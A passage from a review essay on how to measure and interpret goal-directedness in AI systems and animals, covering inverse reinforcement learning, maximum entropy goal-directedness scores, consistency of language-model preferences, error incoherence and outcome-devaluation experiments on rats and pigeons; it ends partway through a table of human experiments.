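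In one example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square called *x*, sometimes passing through another square, *y*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also value *y* and choose its path accordingly. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one rearranged grid, the agent goes to *y* instead if reaching *x* takes at least 11 steps and reaching *y* takes at most 4.

If experimenters could arrange the environment however they liked, they would need few experiments to measure how much an agent values each state. They first have the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for its favourite each round, and find its least favourite in the same way. They then offer it gambles. Suppose a mouse likes cheese best and an empty corner least. To find out how much it likes apple, the experimenters let it choose between apple for certain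 and a gamble that yields either cheese or the empty corner. If it switches to the gamble once the probability of cheese passes 0.6, apple is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 (the empty corner) to 1 (cheese). For *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε).

Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated a grid of 100 squares in which they could only move walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single arrangement of walls typically misjudged some square by more than 5.

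All of this holds only if the agent behaves optimally. The anti-rational mouse would make the same choices as the cheese-seeker in all these experiments, so the experimenters would conclude that it loves cheese. Experiments are better at testing the habit explanation. If a draught carries the smell away from the cheese and the mouse finds the cheese anyway, it can't just be following the smell. But someone could still propose a more elaborate habit that covers the new case. So experiments can resolve ambiguities that come from untried situations, but not ones that come from not knowing how rational the agent is.

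### Predicting a system whose goal is known

Amin and Singh try to infer goals from behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that observers already know an AI system's goal, and ask how well those observers could predict what the system would do in a new environment. They make three other generous assumptions. The system behaves as if guided by a *world model*, a causal model of its surroundings. The world model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed the system. The system always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. Bellot and colleagues claim only that a causal model can represent how the system behaves, not that the system contains one.

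In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its goal is for patients to recover. Patients have one of two blood pressure levels, and 40% are at level 1. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Suppose the AI has to treat people who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. It might seem obvious that the AI would choose treatment 1.

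The data don't show which treatment would cure more of the new patients. Unobserved traits may affect both blood pressure and recovery, and nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at level 1. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that both fit the data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would cure 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has.

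Observers can still calculate how large the disagreement could be, by assuming the best or the worst about the 60% they haven't seen. With treatment 1, between 40% and 100% of patients would recover. With treatment 0 it would be between 20% and 80%. In the AI's estimate, the advantage of treatment 1 must therefore lie between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In general, if *z* is the new condition, the smallest possible advantage of decision *d* over decision *d\** is

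P_d(z, success) − [P_d\*(z, success) + 1 − P_d\*(z)]

Here P_d(z, success) is the probability, in the observed environment, that condition *z* holds and the outcome is good when the system takes decision *d*. The term 1 − P_d\*(z) is the share of cases nobody has seen under that condition. A more complicated version allows for what the system knows about each patient. If the whole expression is positive, observers can rule out the system choosing *d\**. In this example it is −0.4 for one treatment and −0.8 for the other, so they can't rule out either. If 95% of patients had been at level 1 all along, the unseen share would have been only 5%, and a firm prediction would have been much more likely.

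Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. Whenever no decision meets it, there are world models that fit all the data and lead to different choices. They also vary the assumptions:

- Observing the system in several environments narrows the range.
- If the system learns that something has changed but nobody knows how, observers can't rule out any decision, however much data they have.
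- Some beliefs are hidden even in the familiar environment. Behaviour never shows whether the system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. It does partly constrain what the system believes about harm.
- If the system has actually learned a proxy for the intended goal, and observers know nothing about how the two are related, its behaviour in new environments is unconstrained. Suppose instead that recovery satisfies the proxy at least 90% of the time. The lower bound on the advantage of treatment 1 is then −0.64, compared with −0.4 when they know the goal exactly.

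Even if a researcher correctly identifies a system's goal and the system is perfectly competent, the researcher may predict its behaviour badly without knowing its beliefs. A goal-directedness score that is tested by how well it predicts behaviour in new situations may therefore fail the test even when it is based on the right goal.

### Reading goals into everything

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) takes a less restrictive approach, in which the observer chooses both the goal and the beliefs. Its mathematical framework, inspired by Dennett, describes a system only by how its outputs depend, perhaps randomly, on its inputs. To treat the system as an agent, an observer imagines a world it could be interacting with and defines some event in that world as success. The imagined world represents what the system believes, so it needn't resemble the system's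 real surroundings. The observer may attribute this goal and these beliefs if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of succeeding at least once.

Every system has at least one interpretation in which its behaviour is optimal, because an observer can imagine a world where success doesn't depend on what the system does. Any behaviour is optimal in that world, just as it is under a zero utility function.

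One way to exclude such trivial readings is to require that the system's behaviour be the *only* optimal behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, those that never act at random. Any deterministic system passes because the observer can imagine a world in which a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. A rock would pass, on the reading that it believes it must lie still. A system that acts randomly, such as a mouse that goes towards the cheese eight times in ten, would fail, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would succeed just as often.

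Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the system receives new information does not help either. If an interpretation is allowed now and the observer updates it by Bayes' rule, the updated version will be allowed at the next step. The only oddity is that the observer has to assume, when updating, that the system has not succeeded yet.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed classifying systems as agents or mere devices by whether their behaviour looks like the solution to some task. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) later questions whether this could distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. If every deterministic behaviour is the unique solution to some task, being a solution doesn't set a system apart as an agent. Orseau and colleagues' classification depends on the assumption that they already have well-defined classes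 of agents and devices.

The objection doesn't rule out every way of separating the two. McGregor and colleagues say their framework leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and computation explain the difference. Such limits do change their results. For example, the only optimal strategy for a driver who can't remember which junctions he has passed may be to decide at random whether to turn off.

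Looking inside the system might also help. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require an interpretation to assign a belief to each of the system's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) When the system moves from one internal state to another, the belief must change according to Bayes' rule, and the system's actions must be optimal given its beliefs and goal. This is stricter than requiring an interpretation to fit only the system's behaviour. But the beliefs only have to be consistent, not true, and Biehl and Virgo still define an agent as a system *together with* an interpretation of it.

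### An internal fact, a real pattern, or neither

None of these results shows that goals are unreal, because a system can have a property that the evidence doesn't reveal. Their meaning depends on what a goal is, and there are at least three views about that.

Some people think a goal is a fact about a system's internals. Davidson, for example, holds that real desires must cause an action, and Kagan and colleagues insist that agency is a property of the system. On this view, ground truth exists and behaviour is imperfect evidence for it. At most one of the three mice in the table is the real one, and somebody who knew enough about its brain could say which. A measure of goal-directedness would be wrong if it disagreed with the internal facts, however well it predicted behaviour. But it is hard to say which internal facts count, and goals may also depend partly on what is outside the system.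 An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same thing, and nothing in her head alone makes this so.

Dennett takes a middle position. His early view was openly pragmatic. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as holding that people can settle whether a computer is an intentional system without asking whether it really has beliefs. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a more developed account, in which beliefs and desires are real in the way that patterns are. A pattern is real if it allows someone to describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Suppose somebody has recorded where the cheese was in 1,000 trials and wants to record which way the mouse went. Listing the moves takes 1,000 bits. If the mouse went towards the cheese 80% of the time, writing "towards the cheese" and listing the exceptions takes about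 720 bits. If the mouse moved at random, this method would save nothing.

This gives Dennett a reason to reject the goals that seem meaningless. "Its output never changes" fully describes the broken thermostat, so adding a desire for 20 degrees only makes the description longer. The unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would exclude such goals for a similar reason.

If goals are patterns, there is a fact about how well a goal-based description does on a particular set of data compared with particular alternatives. A measure can get this wrong, for instance by overlooking a shorter description. But there is no further fact about what the system's goals are. If two accounts of what someone wants did equally well on all of that person's behaviour, Dennett would say that no deeper fact makes one of them right. He would therefore see no fact about which of the three mice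 is the real one, unless they behaved differently somewhere. How much shorter a goal-based description is also depends on the language used to write the descriptions, so some frame-dependence remains.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within a certain time, and it is hard to distinguish these without precise definitions that would be impractical outside toy examples. They also point out that agents respond to each other, and that modelling what one agent thinks about what another thinks quickly requires too much computation. Finally, they tried to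 use a small neural network's weights to identify the task it had learned, and did no better than chance.

They think there is no ground truth for goal-directedness itself, and that it is a mistake to treat a score as a measure of an underlying property. They would still keep the measures, which they accept may be useful if researchers state their modelling assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. But they would prefer to put AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms.

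Their arguments support caution better than they support the conclusion. A question can have an answer even if finding it would take too much computation. It can be unclear exactly what the tennis player wanted but clear that she wasn't trying to lose. How well a model fits a system can also be objective, as it is for a map and a coastline. If so, their position is closer to Dennett's than it looks, and much of the remaining difference is over whether a good fit counts as "having a goal". Their simulations don't entirely avoid the problem either, because anyone who records persistence has to decide what the agent is persisting in.

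Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reach a similar conclusion from anthropology and sociology. They think agency is a status that people assign in their dealings with one another, so it can change with the observer and with the legal or technical setting. The closest thing to ground truth would then be a record of how people and institutions treat a system. They warn that companies may have an incentive to promote their models as agents, because the public might then blame the model for harm instead of the company that built it.

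## What does a score based on predicting behaviour measure?

Dennett's view lends itself to calculation because we can measure how useful goals are for predicting behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a goal-based prediction of a system's behaviour with a mechanical one. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal-based prediction with chance.

### Agents against devices

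Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by what it optimises. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which kind of description predicts its behaviour better without becoming too complicated. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that proposed moves in the go-playing program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. That network can play well without searching ahead, so on this account a purely reactive system can be an agent.

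Suppose an observer has recorded a system's inputs *x* and outputs *y*. For each possible goal *u*, the observer works out how probable those outputs would be if the system were pursuing *u*, and then averages over the goals, using weights that express how plausible each goal was beforehand. The same procedure works for each device rule *d*:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)  and  M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

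If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

If the outputs had a probability of 0.03 under the agent descriptions and 0.01 under the device descriptions, the system would be an agent with probability 0.75. Each agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of ε.

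The result depends heavily on how the observer weights the descriptions. In theory, the observer could give each description a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. But one possible device rule is a general program that takes any goal and works out how to pursue it. The observer can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, the length of that program, so the probability of agency can't rise above a certain ceiling, however much evidence there is. Penalising devices for running time as well weakens this effect, but agents' planning isn't penalised, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the length penalty on goals, but a system's behaviour doesn't determine how large that correction should be.

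They tried a simpler version in a simulated maze, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent was heading for one of the balloons, while each possible device reacted only to the square in front of it and its own last move. They chose the triangle's path themselves. The table gives −ln of the path's probability under each description, so a lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

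| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 if agents can switch goals, 92.1 if not | Agent if they can switch |
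| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

Most people would expect the first four verdicts. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as agency because the difficulty of reaching that balloon outweighs the detours.

The result for the fifth path depends heavily on the observer's assumptions. The triangle is almost certainly an agent if the observer assumes that agents can change their minds, and almost certainly a device if not. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective.

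The random path also shows that the formula cannot reject both descriptions. Guessing each of the 100 moves with probability 1/4 would give 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which beats both. The 92% therefore means only that the device description did less badly than the other.

### Deriving MEG

MacDermott and colleagues' score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), measures how much better than random guessing an observer predicts a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a particular utility function with some degree of competence.

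Calculating the score requires a prediction of how a system would behave if it pursued a utility function *U*. Expecting perfect behaviour would be too strict, because a single mistake would refute the hypothesis that the system pursues *U*. The calculation therefore considers every average utility the system could attain, from the worst to the best. Many policies may attain the same average. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time might succeed 80% of the time on each side, or 100% on the left and 60% on the right. For each average, the calculation uses the policy with the highest *entropy*, the most random one, because it assumes nothing about the system beyond its average utility. For the mouse, this is the policy that succeeds 80% of the time on each side.

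For a single decision, all these policies have the same form. If *s* is what the system observes and *d* is a possible action, then

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over all the available actions *d′*. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the system becomes more certain to take the best action, and if β is negative it favours the worst. With +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). Setting β = ln 2 gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

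The score is the average log-probability that the best of these policies gives to the system's real behaviour, minus the log-probability from guessing among the *n* available actions:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction comes from β = ln 2:

- With the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- By chance: ln 0.5 = −0.69
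- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

The score is measured in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese becomes perfectly predictable as β tends to infinity, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

In this simple case, MEG equals the saving that Dennett uses to judge whether a pattern is real. Recording 1,000 moves takes about 280 fewer bits, a saving of 0.19 nats per move. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each move by the 80% mouse multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy by about 1.2 on average, and each move by the perfect mouse doubles them.

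Evidence accumulates with each decision, so a system that makes more decisions can score higher. If the 80% mouse faces four separate choices like this one, it scores 0.77, more than a perfect mouse can get from one choice. Researchers therefore can't compare raw scores from tasks of different lengths.

When one decision affects the next, the value of an action has to include what it makes possible later. MacDermott and colleagues calculate this value by working backwards from the final step, then adjust β until the model policy's average utility matches the real system's. This requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

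### Scale, influence and avoidance

MEG doesn't change if someone doubles all the utilities, because the best β halves. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would change the score even though the behaviour hadn't changed. The average log-probability would improve from −0.13 to −0.018 for the mouse that never misses, but worsen from −0.53 to −0.82 for the 80% mouse, which is below chance.

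A system also scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. Suppose an observer proposes that the mouse is trying to make it rain. Every policy produces the same amount of rain, so the most random policy that produces that amount is to move at random. The hypothesis therefore predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance.

A mouse that always walks away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always walks towards it. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable as β tends to minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They also suggest that anyone who disagrees can simply make the score negative whenever the system does worse than a random policy. Either way, Armstrong and Mindermann's three mice would get identical scores, because MEG depends only on the policy and the environment.

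### Scores on the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move would. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They calculated two scores. The first used this known utility function. For the second, they treated the utility function as unknown and trained a small neural network to find the one over squares that best predicted the program's behaviour.

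In the first experiment, they made the program act at random some of the time:

| Share of random moves | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. But the known-utility score is already very low when only 10% of the moves are random. By comparison, an optimal program whose goal was a single square scored 37.8 in the next experiment. This is probably because MEG's model policies make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, while a program that moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour. If so, MEG depends on what kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

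The second experiment used only optimal programs and made the task easier by widening the goal:

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score mostly falls, then rises slightly at the end. Doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing the goal when more policies would do well. The unknown-utility score stays high because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the real one does. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, though it should be at least as high if the network can represent the real utility function. It is lower because the search can settle on a utility function that isn't the best one, so unknown-utility scores are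 lower bounds.

The researchers knew what these programs had been optimised for, which is rare, and with the wider goals a different utility function scored highest. A high unknown-utility score is therefore evidence that some goal predicts the behaviour, but the best-fitting goal may not be the one that produced it.

### Directed at what?

MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer allows the utility function to use. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. No utility function defined on getting cheese predicts its moves better than chance, so it scores zero. If the observer instead defines the utility function on the mouse's movements and gives +1 to going left, the same mouse scores 0.69.

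Any policy without randomness can get the maximum score, because an observer can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does. A language model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would score as maximally directed at writing those replies. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model against its own text wouldn't be very insightful. They recommend choosing variables that exclude the system's actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. For a coding assistant, a suitable variable might be whether the finished program passes its tests.

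Leaving out a variable can be just as misleading. Suppose an assistant books a flight to Paris or Rome, whichever the user asks for, and users ask for each equally often. An observer who looks only at the destination will see Paris booked half the time and give the assistant a score of zero. If the utility function can also depend on the request, the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that, in general, the goal-directedness of systems that follow instructions is fully visible only when the instruction is among the variables.

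A high score also doesn't show whether a goal is an end or a means. Suppose the mouse's movements affect its chances of surviving the winter only by getting it cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it must then score at least as high for cheese as for survival. Researchers can therefore find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting to see whether the mouse survives, but they can't infer from the score that it wants cheese for its own sake.

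The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the environment, and so get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures how much evidence a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence.

### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG on variations of the mouse example. Working out the scores shows which of their objections survive.

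In one variation, there is no cheese in the grid, so MEG is zero for every policy, for the same reason as with the rain. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every strategy is optimal in this grid, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and any agent counts as directed at anything outside its influence. They acknowledge that MEG is zero here, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. This is hard to accept if the score measures evidence, because no behaviour provides any. They are right, though, that zero is ambiguous, since a mouse that searches every corner gets the same score as one that wanders. Putting cheese in the grid on some days would distinguish the two.

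Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They accept that MEG may already handle this case, and it does if the model gives the stone only one action, because there is then nothing to predict. The result changes if the model also lets the stone go left or right. The stone always stays, and the best prediction comes from supposing that it avoids cheese, which rules out one of the three actions and raises the probability of staying from 1/3 to 1/2. Because the model includes actions the stone can't take, the stone appears mildly averse to cheese, with a score of ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41, or −0.41 in the version with negative scores.

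In the next example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. MEG is again zero if the only variable is whether the mouse reaches the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that an observer could also distinguish the routes. If the utility function can reward falling in from the left, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69. The score therefore depends on the choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, and this is a good reason to publish the variables with the score.

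A more serious problem arises when two mice each smell the cheese, observe the other's decision and choose where to go at the same time. If each decision influences the other, the causal graph contains a loop, and MEG is defined only for graphs without loops. But if the moves are simultaneous, neither mouse can react to the other's current move, and if each reacts to the other's previous move, drawing the steps separately removes the loop. A researcher could then treat the second mouse's policy as part of the environment and calculate a score for the first, but the score would hold only against that policy. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese to mislead the second and then doubles back, the researcher needs to know how the second mouse responds to bluffs to recognise the detour as good strategy.

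Their last difficulty is how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just the protein in it? Suppose each trial offers one piece, which is equally likely to be cheddar or brie. One mouse always goes to the piece, and another always goes to cheddar but moves at random when the piece is brie. Their scores are:

| | Utility for any cheese | Utility for cheddar only |
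|---|---|---|
| Goes to every piece | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Goes to cheddar, ignores brie | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The goal "any cheese" fits the first mouse better and "cheddar" fits the second better, so MEG can distinguish a general goal from a specific one when the trials vary the relevant detail. If every piece were cheddar, both mice would score 0.69 for both goals. An observer can always think of another detail that the trials didn't vary, so this objection never goes away completely, but it applies only to those details.

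### A consistent ranking

Another approach is to ask whether a system's choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they preferred. They used 500 outcomes and presented pairs in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *o* varies around an average μ(o) with variance σ²(o), so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

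P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, turns the standardised difference into a probability. If the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the preferences are close to a single ranking.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also counted *cycles*, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its prizes, and valued an intermediate state according to where it was likely to lead. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

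These are real regularities, because a ranking of 500 fixed outcomes can fail to fit any utility function, and the smaller models' rankings often did. By contrast, any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains.

But a model can rank outcomes without pursuing them. When it answers "A" to choose the outcome in which someone receives a parrot, its answer has no influence on whether anyone receives one. The model's MEG for that outcome is therefore zero, however consistent its answers are. Similarly, a chess commentator can rank positions perfectly, including by how likely they are to lead to a win, without caring who wins.

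In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Cycles again became rarer as capability increased. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. These choices are better evidence than stated preferences because they determine what the model does next, but they don't show that a model would work to get the task it prefers.

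In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferred outcomes motivate models' work. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome the sponsor had offered.

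Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons with work done for a low-ranked one, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, because work written under an explicit plea for effort won 76.8% of the time against work without one. They may not have treated the sponsor as credible. Attaching a harmful outcome did make the work worse, which suggests the models didn't ignore the consequences altogether, though this may be a trained reaction to harmful wording. At least for these tasks, a consistent ranking of outcomes didn't predict which ones the models would work harder for.

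Consistency also depends on how researchers ask. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models to estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, a $50 payment should make them indifferent to swapping. The models' answers broke rules like this so often and by so much that no single utility function could summarise them. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But they show that models which can rank options neatly may not have a consistent scale behind the ranking.

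### Consistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look for consistency in what models get wrong. They ask the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers scatter:

Error = Bias² + Variance  and  Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

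An error-incoherence of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 means its mistakes are entirely scatter. The researchers compared the model's answers to multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. For programming tasks, they compared the tests its code passed with a perfect result.

In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, larger models became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed level or became less coherent. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit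 of a wrong goal.

The measure alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose one archer's arrows land on average 3 cm to the left of the bullseye with a variance of 1, so her error is 9 + 1 = 10 and her error-incoherence is 0.1. Another archer's arrows centre on the bullseye with the same variance, so his error and error-incoherence are both 1. He scores as completely incoherent, yet he is much better at hitting the target. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the commentator RobertM makes a similar objection, and adds that a broken model which gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent.

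Hägele and colleagues say that the measure needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. The researchers choose that target, and if a system consistently misses it, that doesn't show the system has a different one. The first archer may secretly prefer a spot 3 cm to the left, or her bow may have a bent sight. In either case, her arrows would land in the same place until somebody straightened the sight.

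## Does the behaviour change when its consequences change?

If we straighten the archer's bent sight and her arrows then hit the bullseye, the sight was causing the misses. If she adjusts her aim so that they keep landing 3 cm to the left, she probably wants them there. Psychologists have run similar experiments on animals for decades. They change what an action leads to, or how much the animal wants the result, and see whether the animal changes what it does.

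### A lever and a spoiled food

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or out of habit, because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell. They trained hungry rats to earn one kind of food by pressing a lever, and gave them another kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food, by making the rats ill after they ate it, and the other group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food for it.

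The rats that had gone off the earned food pressed less. No food came during the test, so a rat couldn't learn by trial and error that pressing now brought something nasty. It had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is nasty. The other group had also been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

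Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. It helps distinguish the three mice that behave identically but have different goals. If cheese starts to make them ill, the cheese-seeker should stay away, while the habitual mouse should keep walking towards the smell. The anti-rational mouse, which dislikes cheese and always picks the option it likes least, should also keep going, since cheese is now even worse. But this last prediction assumes that illness makes cheese less valuable to the mouse. A mouse that stays away could still be an anti-rational one that has come to like cheese because of the illness. Hardly anyone would believe this explanation, but the experiment alone doesn't rule it out.

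de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe a further finding from animal research. After moderate training, rats press less for a food they have gone off, but after long training they keep pressing. Psychologists therefore call the moderately trained behaviour goal-directed and the overtrained behaviour a habit. Before the devaluation, an observer might have seen no difference between them.

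### A belief, a desire and a pigeon

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a strict criterion that they first proposed in 1990. Under their criterion, an animal's action deserves an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome, and that the action is rational given both. Experimenters can test the desire by devaluing the outcome, and the belief by changing what the action causes.

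One way to test this is an *omission schedule*, in which the action prevents the reward. In Heyes and Dickinson's example, a pigeon has learned that a small visual signal comes before food, and pecks at the signal whenever it appears. The experimenters then withhold food on every trial in which the pigeon pecks. Pecking dies out, since the signal no longer precedes food. But once the pigeon stops pecking, the food returns, the signal becomes attractive again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles often continue indefinitely.

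Allen and Bekoff suggested that animals on these schedules might still believe that their action brings food, because they get food some of the time. In one experiment, chicks that had to back away from a food bowl to be fed still succeeded on about 30% of trials. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the timing. The pigeon resumes pecking just after a run of trials in which *not* pecking brought food, which is the opposite of what it would do if it were acting on the supposed belief. The pigeon's behaviour does change when its consequences change, but it depends on the pairing of signal and food rather than on the effect of pecking.

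The criterion can also miss real beliefs and desires. An experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting them to work harder for sugar water, and conclude that they have no desire for it when they don't. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats do adjust, but only if they have previously tasted both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Until then, they don't know how valuable sugar water is when they are thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson therefore accept that a single negative result is weak evidence. They still want a test that some things can fail, because people see purposes so readily that they are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light that way.

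### When people keep pressing

If long training turns goal-directed behaviour into habit, a good test should detect the change in people too. Only one published experiment, with 31 participants, had found it when de Wit and colleagues reported their own five attempts:

| Participants | What they worked for | How it lost its value | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Avoiding a shock to one wrist | Electrodes disconnected | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
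| 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | Earpiece removed | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| 43 | Fictitious coins | News of a market crash | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
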